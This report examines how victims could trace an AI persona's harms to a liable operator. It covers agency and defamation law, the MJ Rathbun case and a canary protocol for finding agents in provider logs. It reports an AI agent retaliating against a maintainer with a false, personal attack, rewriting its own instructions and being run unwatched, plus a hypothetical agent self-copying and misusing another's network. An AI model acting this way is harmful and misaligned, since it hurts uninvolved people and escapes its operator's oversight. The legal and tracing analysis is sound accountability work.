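# Tracing responsibility from an AI persona to a liable operator

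## What must be shown to hold someone liable for an AI persona

An AI persona is the named character or account through which an AI system deals with people, such as a shop's chatbot, a companion in an app, or a social media profile that posts by itself. Some personas run on an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as posting, buying or running code with little human direction. When a persona harms someone, only a person or a company can be held liable, and the victim often cannot tell who that is.

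Take an invented case. A persona called Marla Quill writes on a neighbourhood forum that the owner of a phone repair shop sells stolen handsets. The accusation is false, and customers stay away. The shopkeeper can see an account name, a profile picture and the post. To win damages from anyone she has to establish three links:

1. From the act to a particular agent. Some running piece of software wrote and published the post, and she has to show which. The account name does not settle it, since several agents can share an account and a human can type into it too.
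2. From that agent to a principal, meaning the natural or legal person on whose behalf it acts.
3. From the principal to a legal duty that the principal breached, with her loss as the result.

Attribution means establishing which agent did an act and which principal that agent acted for. It does not establish whether the principal had a duty to anyone. For example, when a company's chatbot misleads a customer on the company's own website, it is clear whose chatbot it is, and the dispute is over whether the company owes the customer anything.

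### Who may stand behind the persona

Five parties may be behind Marla Quill's post. A model provider trained or hosts the underlying model. A fine-tuner may have trained that model further before anyone used it. An operator chose the persona's name, wrote its instructions and launched it. A hosting platform, in this case the forum, carries what the persona publishes. A user may have typed the request that led to the post.

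In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, convened more than twenty people from government, universities, law firms and technology companies to discuss who should answer for AI agents. The annex to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) goes through the chain party by party, with separate rows for the makers of tools and of workflow software. In condensed form, and with the fine-tuner and the forum added, the picture is roughly this:

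| Party | What it controls | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, model design, safety tests and guardrails; access, if customers reach the model through its servers | Requests that pass through its servers, but little of the purpose behind them; nothing once someone runs a downloaded copy |
| Fine-tuner | The extra training data and the behaviour it produces | Its own data and test results, but not later use, unless it also hosts the model |
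| Operator | The persona's name and instructions, its tools and permissions, how closely a human watches it | The instructions and whatever logs it keeps, but not the inner workings of the model |
| Hosting platform | Terms of use, accounts, removal of posts | Account details and posts, but often not which model wrote them |
| User | Prompts, and approval of actions where the system asks for it | The conversation on the screen |

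Control and knowledge are split between the provider and the operator. The provider has the most control over how the model behaves in general but, as IMDA's group noted, limited knowledge of where people will use it. The operator knows exactly what the persona is for but cannot retrain the model. The shopkeeper deals only with the forum, which probably holds an email address and some connection records.

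One party can also fill several of these roles. A hobbyist who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and runs it on a home computer is its fine-tuner, operator and user, and the company that trained the model has no record of any of it.

The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* adds the complication that several parties contribute to a single output. The trainer shapes the model's weights, the host adds system instructions, a developer wraps the model in further prompts, and the user types a request. It matters a great deal to a court whether someone tested the system badly, knew of the risk and went ahead, or accepted this failure to avoid a worse one, but an outsider reading the post about stolen handsets cannot tell which happened without internal logs.

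### Why the AI cannot be the defendant

In most legal systems, a claimant cannot sue an AI persona such as Marla Quill, because a defendant must be a legal person: a human being, a company or some other body that can hold rights and owe duties. According to an overview in the Solicitors Journal, AI agents cannot own property, make contracts in their own right or be held liable. Because an AI agent has no assets, a claimant could not collect on a judgment against it.

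The word "agent" causes confusion because it has unrelated histories in computer science and law. Desai and Riedl (2026) compare the two meanings in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In computer science, a rational agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and picks the action it expects to score best on some measure of performance. In law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A program can meet the first definition without meeting the second, so Desai and Riedl advise against applying agency law directly to software. They instead use it as a list of harms that engineers should design against.

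The standard position in US agency law is that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the field, takes this position in section 1.04, comment e, and classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Courts often follow the Restatement, although it does not bind them. Deborah DeMott, who led its drafting, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. If the program malfunctions, even in ways its designer or user never anticipated, the user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine malfunctions. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee went off on a "frolic" of their own, but on DeMott's account the user of a program cannot plead that the program did so. Her account therefore conflicts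 directly with the defence that the AI acted by itself.

A claimant in negligence must still show what the user did wrong with the machine. DeMott's fax machine argument establishes only that no second legal actor stands between the user and the act, not that the user was careless.

The same comment in the Restatement limits its classification to programs "at present", and Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, used that limit to argue for a different treatment of newer systems. Powell argued that the drafters had in mind simple automated programs that follow fixed rules. Systems that plan and adapt to unforeseen events, in Powell's view, are different enough to deserve recognition as persons for the purposes of agency law, either directly or through a company that the system controls. That has not become the prevailing view. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*,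 still applies the line about instrumentalities to AI agents that browse and shop, and concludes that only the company behind the code can hold or exceed delegated authority.

Writers on AI nonetheless speak of an agent's "principal", which is a useful word as long as it only names someone to look for. Older cases on human agents suggest how much evidence it takes to connect a name to a party behind it. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), one of two such cases DeMott discusses, a company had paid $8,000 to sponsor a website that published an allegedly defamatory message. The court refused to hold the sponsor vicariously liable because it had no right to control what the website published, and its hope of benefiting was not enough.

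In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man using an email address with Recovery Express's domain name arranged to buy scrap railcars, took them away, and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court held that a company email address shows some association with the company but does not by itself give a stranger reason to think the holder may commit the company to such a deal. Similarly, if Marla Quill's profile carried the logo of a rival repair shop, the shopkeeper would have a reason to investigate the rival but little more to establish its liability.

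### What a claimant has to prove

Most commercial disputes over AI will start with contract law, since the companies in the chain usually have agreements with one another that allocate the risk. The shopkeeper has no agreement with any of them. Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so she has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract.

The natural claim for a false accusation is defamation, and the claimant must show that the defendant published the words. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), a statement by a panel of English lawyers and academics, addresses this requirement. It does not bind courts but will probably influence them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel would treat anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication as a publisher.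 A party is more likely to count as one if it reviewed the AI's output by hand before it went out, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. An operator who reads every post before it appears is therefore easier to treat as a publisher than one who reads none, even though failing to check posts is easier to call careless.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard the duty required, and that this caused her a loss that was not too remote. Liability depends largely on what the defendant could have foreseen. As IMDA's group discussed, courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee that type of harm, not exactly how it would happen, so a defendant may be liable even if it could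 not predict what its software would do. For example, a firm that deploys a trading agent may not foresee the agent stealing from other users' accounts, but it can certainly foresee the agent losing people money. Some members went further and suggested that since everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, everyone who builds or deploys one has foreseen that behaviour. Others thought general-purpose agents might still cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen, in which case there may be no one who is liable.

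Strict liability requires no proof of fault. The claimant must show that the harm came from something for which the law makes the defendant bear the risk, and having taken precautions is no defence. An English example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The law treats keepers of wild animals similarly. Some of IMDA's members thought the escaping water was a good analogy for an agent that departs from its instructions. Others were wary of classing AI agents as dangerous things, and the group also worried that strict liability would treat careful and reckless developers alike.

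Product liability is the form of strict liability most likely to reach the companies at the top of the chain. The claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products. Singapore's rules do not cover losses from AI. The doctrine developed around appliances, cars and medicines, and it suits cases where a persona leads someone into physical injury better than cases where it ruins a reputation.

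That leaves vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for a wrong that someone else committed. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. The claimant must prove the employee's wrong, the employment and the scope, but not any wrong by the employer. This helps victims, but the rule does not extend to AI. Mishcon de Reya reports the UK panel's reasoning that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable when a human employee negligently misuses AI. Some duties also cannot be delegated, so a hospital that must treat patients safely is likely to be liable for harm from an AI it used, even if using the AI was not negligent.

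So treating software as a tool both helps and hurts the shopkeeper. The operator cannot blame the persona as an employer might blame a rogue employee. But if a human assistant had written the post in the course of the job, the shopkeeper would not have needed to show that the employer was at fault. *Agents Aren't Agents* proposes removing that difference by treating everything an AI agent does as within the scope of its work, which would make the company providing it liable for all of it. No court in these sources has adopted that rule.

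Opinions differ on how hard this is to prove. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law mostly fits. Courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment, and Herbosch argues that AI needs similar adjustments rather than a new regime. Most of IMDA's group agreed about the principles but disagreed about the evidence. Some saw ordinary difficulties of proof, while others thought a claimant would find it close to impossible to pinpoint a fault in a trained model or its data.

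Looking at the cases rather than the doctrines, I think both camps have a point. In a libel case, anyone can read the harmful words, and the missing fact is who was behind them. But when several agents carry out a long chain of actions, even the principal may be unsure what went wrong.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the problem of identifying AI systems in two. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals.

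In their illustration, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and a crowd-sourced mapping service, and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Nobody claims the AI agent listed in the logs, and the cheap AI agents no longer exist.

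With thin identity, the investigators would know which human or company had sent the agent that chose the contractor's network. Even this requires telling agents apart, or else one agent's act is attributed to another agent's principal. Anyone who runs agents risks liability and so has a reason, even without bad intent, to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting a fresh copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

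Thick identity serves a more ambitious purpose, which is to let the law penalise AI agents directly. Arbel and colleagues want this because a principal may be abroad, dead or judgment-proof (liable in law but without the money or insurance to pay), and because even a careful and solvent principal cannot watch every decision. They compare the situation to a shop employee committing a murder, where it would be perverse if the law could reach only the employer. To penalise an agent, one has to know where it begins and ends, so they propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, to establish those boundaries.

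The case for holding an AI itself liable is weakest on whether penalties would work. *Agents Aren't Agents* holds that liability cannot discipline a model, which has no reputation or freedom to lose, and that any improvement has to come through the company that provides it. Arbel and colleagues reply, in effect, that penalties can work without feelings, because an agent competent enough to pursue a goal will avoid whatever sets the goal back, including the loss of money and computing power. That may be true of future systems, but a shopkeeper with a libel claim today needs thin identity, which links the AI to a person or company that can be held liable.

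### What attribution gives the claimant

Suppose the forum's records lead to a man who runs the persona Marla Quill. The shopkeeper has someone to name in a lawsuit and, just as important, she knows who holds the evidence. The persona's instructions probably show whether anybody told it to attack local traders, and its logs may show whether anybody was watching it. She can only guess at both until she finds the operator, and by then the evidence may be gone, because the prospect of liability gives companies and individuals a reason to discard logs.

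Her claim depends on what she finds. If the man instructed the persona to invent scandals about shops on her street, she has a strong case. If he asked for cheerful local news, tested the persona for a month and checked on it every evening, there may be no breach of duty, even though the post is false and damaging and the operator is known. She could then consider a claim against the model provider or the forum. But the provider may reasonably say that it guarded against general risks and could not have known about this use. In the United States, the forum may be able to invoke Section 230, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others.

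IMDA's group left open what should happen when everyone in the chain took sensible precautions and the agent caused harm anyway. One possibility is that the shopkeeper bears the loss. The group also mentioned duties to keep records, and presumptions that would make it easier for victims to prove their claims. Neither would help the shopkeeper against an operator who lives outside the court's jurisdiction or has no money.

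## The MJ Rathbun case: an agent whose operator stayed anonymous

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. The case resembles the hypothetical Marla Quill case, except that MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously and described the setup in some detail.

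### From rejected code to apology

The agent had an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers keep and discuss their code. On 10 February it submitted a request to add a small change meant to make the library faster. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for every new contribution, and its maintainers had reserved this task as practice for beginners. Shambaugh saw from the account's profile that the contributor was an AI agent, so he closed the request.

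During the night the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the closed request. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the affair, that the agent had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It claimed that he had rejected the code because AI threatened him and he wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back".

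The agent then apologised. The apology survives as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, and its web address has the same date as the attack, 11 February. In it, the agent called its earlier response "personal and unfair" and accepted that maintainers have good reasons for the limits they set. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

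Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and had to retract the article. He worried less about humans finding the attack, since they could at least ask him about it, than about a future employer's AI system finding it and reporting that he was prejudiced.

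Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove their claim by posting a code on one of the agent's accounts. Six days after the attack, an unnamed person published a statement on the agent's blog. The statement, much of which Shambaugh reproduces, described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes its apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

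### The setup

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model work by itself on someone's computer, with access to the web and online accounts. The operator ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's personal data, and gave it its own accounts. The operator also switched it between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

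Scheduled reminders prompted the agent to look for bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog about its work. The operator followed that work by reading the blog and otherwise sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which it read at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It also contained the line "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, but allowed everything else. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could also rewrite the file on its own, which makes it harder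 to say who was responsible for its contents.

### Did a human order the attack?

GitHub shows each account's activity publicly. Shambaugh asked for help analysing it, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh then collected fuller data and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. No single person works like that for two and a half days, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the record does not rule out that someone typed an instruction in the hour or two around the attack.

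The writing style is also decent evidence that a human wrote the operator's statement and a model wrote the attack. The agent's posts had the usual marks of AI text, such as bold type, headings and many dashes, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The statement also used curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. We can't tell much from the style about whether the human asked for the attack, because a model's prose looks much the same either way.

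Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval. In one version of this scenario that he describes, the operator wrote a combative personality file and then paid little attention to the result. Misspelled lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a human wrote the file. The operator would then be at fault for the instructions as well as the lack of supervision.

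At the other end of the range of explanations, the agent made the file more combative by editing it over time. The operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In that case, the operator did not write the harmful instructions but let software with a public blog rewrite its own instructions unsupervised. Earlier versions of the file could help settle which account is right. Shambaugh had asked for that history, but the operator shared only one version.

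Shambaugh gives 20 percent to the possibility that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator could have sent messages at any point in the 59 hours, and nobody outside has seen any logs beyond the activity on GitHub. Profit is a possible motive, because someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story taking off, although Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably did it. If the operator did order the attack, the case is legally straightforward, because the operator is a publisher who used a machine to do the writing.

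The last 5 percent is for the possibility that a human wrote the attack or prompted it by hand in a chat window, with no agent involved. People do pose as bots, and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated humans were behind 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook. On this explanation, it would be an ordinary libel case in which a human used an AI persona as a pseudonym.

The programmer Simon Willison was less sure that the agent had acted independently. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a short comment that borrows Shambaugh's title, he wrote that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such a piece by itself, but that a person could also trivially prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

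Shambaugh's odds are a judgement about his own case rather than a calculation, but they show why a claimant could struggle to prove that a human decided on the attack. In a civil case, the claimant must usually show that a fact is more likely than not. Shambaugh puts the chance of a human decision at only 25 percent, so a claim would have to rest on carelessness unless the operator's private logs showed that a human had made the decision. Shambaugh thinks this question matters less than people suppose, because either way someone now has a tool that makes harassment easy. That is a fair point about public safety, but a court's decision could depend on whether the operator ordered the attack or carelessly allowed it.

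None of this evidence shows who the operator was. Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era* reports that whoever published the statement had access to the agent's GitHub account, but that the statement contained nothing to identify its author, who did not respond to MIT Technology Review. The timing of the agent's activity doesn't help locate the operator either. Much of that activity was in reply to other people, so its busy hours mostly reflected when American users were awake.

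### How a victim could unmask the operator

In the United States, a person can sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that may know who Doe is. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for evidence. In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that a subpoena to GitHub would lead to an email address and one to Google would lead to something else, "and maybe you track them down".

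GitHub would matter mainly as a source of records, since Section 230 probably protects it from liability for the post. It should have the account's email address and the IP addresses used to sign in. An internet provider can often match an IP address to a customer, if it still has the records and the operator did not use a service that hides the address. The email address may be less useful, because the agent had its own accounts and this one may be registered under the name MJ Rathbun.

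Payment records look more promising. Somebody probably paid for the models, and a card payment leads to a bank that has checked its customer's identity. The operator switched between companies, which kept each one from seeing everything the agent did. But the switching could also help a claimant, because every company that charged for its model should have its own billing record, and only one needs to include a real name. It would be difficult to learn which companies to ask and then to have them identify the customer, perhaps by searching their logs for the agent's requests.

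Even a successful search may reveal only the operator's name. US law generally forbids email companies from giving the contents of messages to a private litigant, so the claimant would have to identify the operator and then obtain the instructions given to the agent from that person.

Before allowing any of this, a court has to consider the speaker's right to anonymity, which the US Supreme Court treats as part of the freedom of speech. State courts have developed several tests, and two decisions have been especially influential.

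In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted to identify people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeal court set out what a claimant in this position must do:

1. Try to notify the anonymous speaker, for example by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a reply.
2. Identify the exact statements complained of.
3. Produce enough evidence on each element of the claim to support it if nobody contradicts it.

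If the claimant meets these requirements, the court weighs the strength of the case and the need to identify the speaker against the speaker's right to stay anonymous. Dendrite lost its appeal to unmask the speaker because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

*Doe v. Cahill* (2005) concerned a town councilman in Delaware and an anonymous blog commenter who called him paranoid and wrote of his "mental deterioration". The Delaware Supreme Court kept the duty to notify and dropped the separate weighing of interests. The court required evidence strong enough to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a court throws out claims that no reasonable jury could accept. It made an exception for facts outside the claimant's control. For instance, a public figure need not prove what the speaker knew or believed, because that is nearly impossible without knowing who the speaker is. The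 councilman still lost because the court held that no reasonable reader would take the comments as statements of fact.

Shambaugh would probably fail either test. Most of the attack is guesswork about his motives, such as the claim that he was insecure and afraid of competition, and the Delaware court dismissed similar statements as opinion. He called the post defamatory on his blog, but by 9 March he had told Weiss that he did not think it was libellous, because the untrue parts were "not materially defaming". He might also struggle to prove a loss, since he answered quickly and much of the public took his side.

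The shopkeeper in the invented case would have a much better chance of meeting the tests, because whether she sells stolen handsets is a question of fact and she can show the court her falling sales. The tests therefore keep the operator of an AI agent anonymous when a post is merely nasty, but they do not protect operators in every case.

### Can an operator who never read the post be at fault?

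Even if the attack had contained a damaging false statement of fact and a court had unmasked the operator, the claimant would still have had to prove fault. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, an American claimant must prove that the defendant made a false and defamatory factual claim, that a third party received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted. Fault depends on the defendant's state of mind, and MJ Rathbun's operator claims to have had no thoughts about the post, having neither asked for it nor read it before it appeared.

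That would be a strong defence against a public figure, who has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The US Supreme Court has held that recklessness here means having serious doubts about the truth, and it is hard to have doubts about a text one has never seen. Courts do count deliberate avoidance of the truth against a defendant, but nothing suggests that this operator suspected what the agent would write.

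A private person usually has to prove only negligence. Shambaugh could probably claim to be a private person because few people outside his field knew of him before the attack, and under Supreme Court precedent a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by defaming them.

The case for negligence starts with how the operator set up the agent. The agent had a public blog, orders to post often, a personality file with instructions not to back down, and standing permission to answer critics without asking. It ran on models of a kind well known to make things up. The operator can reply that the agent's job was to fix bugs, that the file also included an instruction not to be unpleasant, and that nobody could have expected a coding tool to retaliate. Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier incident like this one.

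The claimant's argument is slightly stronger. As IMDA's group noted, the question is usually whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm. An unsupervised model that blogs about its dealings with named people will sooner or later publish something false about one of them, even though retaliation over rejected code was a surprise in February 2026. Later operators will find it harder to claim surprise because this case was widely reported.

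Some lawyers would reach the same result by different reasoning. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, suggests that a court could find that someone assisted an AI tool's defamation by giving an agent certain roles and objectives, or by failing to put in safeguards. Both descriptions fit MJ Rathbun's operator quite well. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper arguing that an AI system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

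In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a related American case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that one of these was Walters's failure to show either negligence or actual malice. The ruling would be of only limited help to MJ Rathbun's operator. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT had repeatedly warned the journalist that its output might be wrong, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that the claim was false. The agent's attack, by contrast, was public, and many readers believed it.

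The operator's position is weaker for the days after publication. The agent reported the negative reaction to its post, and the operator answered "you should act more professional". The attack stayed up, and the agent kept running for six days. Under section 577 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who knows that defamatory matter is displayed on their property, and unreasonably fails to remove it, can be liable for its continued publication. The drafters were thinking of walls and noticeboards, and a court might decline to extend the rule to a blog. If it did, the operator could no longer rely on not having read the post before it went up.

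The operator's liability would depend largely on what they wrote to the agent. Their statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out a "not", but a claimant's lawyer would ask whether they did.

The agent's own account is poor evidence. In a GitHub comment, it claimed that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident, which fits the operator's version, but it also claimed to have deployed itself. A similar problem has already reached the courts in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls "sensational" the suit's theory that the chatbot's own statements about Google can help prove actual malice.

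### The arguments over anonymity

The best argument for protecting the operator's name applies to anonymous critics in general. People sue such critics to find out who they are and then punish them by other means, and an unmasking cannot be undone if the lawsuit later fails. The operator had reason to fear a mob, since the story had spread around the world within days. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them because he did not think a witch hunt would help. His offer of anonymity may also be why the public learned anything about the setup. An operator who expected exposure might have deleted the virtual machine and said nothing.

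But anonymity removes the ordinary pressure to behave well. Shambaugh contrasts the operator with Ars Technica, which published the invented quotations that same week. Readers knew whom to blame, the reporter apologised and the magazine answered for the error, while MJ Rathbun's operator faced no comparable consequences. The operator had taken care to shield their own data from the agent, but the agent was free to search for a stranger's data and publish what it found. Shambaugh also warns that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. He wants rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners that platforms would have a duty to enforce.

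The operator's two best defences are also in some tension. *Dendrite* and *Cahill* protect a speaker's anonymity, but an operator who says "I did not write it, order it or read it" has a good answer on fault and a weaker claim that the post was their own protected speech. A court might still protect the operator's name, on the grounds that running a blog is expressive even when a model writes the entries, or that forced disclosure would deter other people from speaking. Neither of these leading decisions addresses the question, because a human wrote the words in both cases.

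No lawsuit appears to have followed. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on its account then stopped. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the party responsible only as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun". In the United States, the deadline to sue for defamation is usually one to three years after publication, depending on the state, so the earliest deadlines will pass in February 2027.

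## Finding the account behind an agent through the model provider's logs

Even if Scott Shambaugh had learned which companies supplied MJ Rathbun's models, he could not have told them which customer to look for. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find that customer. Someone acting for the victim plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the provider then searches its logs for it.

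Investigators can trace an agent to an account this way because most capable agents use a model hosted by a provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agent's own program may run on the operator's computer, but it sends text to the provider whenever it has to decide what to do next. The provider can log that text, the model's reply, the time and the customer's account, but it doesn't see what the agent does with the reply, which is all the victim sees. When an AI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, nobody knew where the attack came from until the findings of two separate investigations were combined.

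### How the protocol works

Chocron and colleagues give the job of planting canaries to an "authority", such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, whose requests the provider can authenticate. In the invented Marla Quill case, the forum's abuse team could do it in four steps:

1. Inject. The team sends Marla Quill a message that includes an invented repair reference, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent has to read the message to answer it, so the reference goes to the model provider along with everything else.
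2. Request. The team notes when the agent read the message and sends the reference to every participating provider, with a short time window around that moment.
3. Search. Each provider looks through the sessions that were active in the window. A session is one continuous run of exchanges with the model, such as a single conversation.
4. Return. The provider draws up a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend a customer itself, or pass the result on for investigation or legal process.

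An agent that answers messages is easy to reach. If an agent instead chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave a canary there, with a tripwire that records when the agent reads it. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else. In both cases the protocol works only while the agent is still running, so it could not help Shambaugh now.

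The repair reference is a lexical canary, an exact string of characters that the provider can find with a plain text search. A long random code is very unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance. However, ordinary processing can destroy it, for example when a voice agent mishears the code or a browsing agent leaves it out of a page summary.

A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as a caller's anger, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page. It can survive rewording. The provider finds it with a classifier, a small model that scores each session for each property.

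A single property, such as the caller being angry, is too common to identify anyone. The authority therefore draws up a list of candidate properties, leaving out those that ordinary content almost never or almost always has. It picks *k* of them at random, tells only the provider which ones, and works all *k* into what the agent reads. A session matches if it was active in the time window and the classifier finds at least *m* of the *k* properties in it (for example, any three of five). The list in the conversation tests had 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

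### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tried the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges about everyday requests, then rewrite some of the user's turns to add the chosen properties. For web agents, they marked 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For cyber agents, they built fifteen practice websites with deliberate security holes and set an AI agent to break into them.

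The search found every exact code placed in a conversation or a practice website's response. The difficulty was getting the code to the model. When another language model first extracted a web page's content, the best-placed visible codes still reached the model more than 60 percent of the time.

The results below are for semantic canaries at *k* = 5. Recovery is the share of marked sessions that matched, and the false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions that matched.

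| Setting | Unmarked items tested | Properties required | Recovery | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | about 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber attacks | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The recovery figures are similar, but the evidence behind them varies a lot. The cyber figure comes from only 28 marked sessions, of which the search found 27, and one more false match among the 150 unmarked sessions would raise the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. In the web and cyber tests, the marked material was also longer than the unmarked material, which gave the classifier more text in which to find the properties. Chocron and colleagues did not compare material of equal length. The conversation figures come from far more data, but a model imitated the customers, and real customers are probably more varied.

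Stricter matching gives a provider fewer false matches but misses more agents. Requiring all five properties on web pages, for instance, cut the false-match rate from 10.6 to 2.0 percent but also lowered recovery from 96.9 to 86.3 percent.

All these figures apply to operators who aren't trying to hide. A determined operator can lower recovery slightly for web pages and greatly for conversations, but doing so tends to make the agent worse at its task.

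### How many innocent sessions would match

Even a false-match rate of 1.5 percent produces many false matches across a provider's traffic. Suppose 10,000 sessions were active in the time window and one belonged to Marla Quill's agent. The search would probably find that session, but it would also return about 150 unrelated sessions (1.5 percent of 9,999). A match picked at random from the list would have less than a 1 percent chance of being the right one.

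A stricter rule, which requires a session to show six of nine planted properties, reduces false matches. In the conversation tests, it had a false-match rate of 0.2 percent and a recovery rate of 79 percent. The list would then include about 20 unrelated sessions, and the session being sought would be missing in about one case out of five.

The authority could instead repeat the looser search with a new message and newly drawn properties, and keep only the sessions that matched both times. If the two rounds were independent, the chance of an innocent session matching twice would be 1.5 percent of 1.5 percent, or about 1 in 4,400.

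| Search among 10,000 sessions | Innocent matches expected | Chance that the true session matches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, one round | 150 | 96.4% |
| 6 of 9, one round | 20 | 79.0% |
| 3 of 5, two independent rounds | 2 | 92.9% |
| 6 of 9, two independent rounds | 0.04 | 62.4% |

In theory, two loose rounds beat one strict round on both counts. Even so, there would be two innocent matches for each true one, so most matches would be wrong. A busy provider may also have a million sessions in the window instead of 10,000, which would multiply every number in the middle column by a hundred.

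The rounds would also probably not be independent. A session matches by chance because of its content, and that content will probably be similar in the next round. A long conversation with an upset customer may show so many of the listed properties that it matches almost any selection. Suppose 3 percent of sessions are of this kind and match half of the time, while the rest never match. The false-match rate is still 1.5 percent, but about 75 innocent sessions would remain after the second round instead of two.

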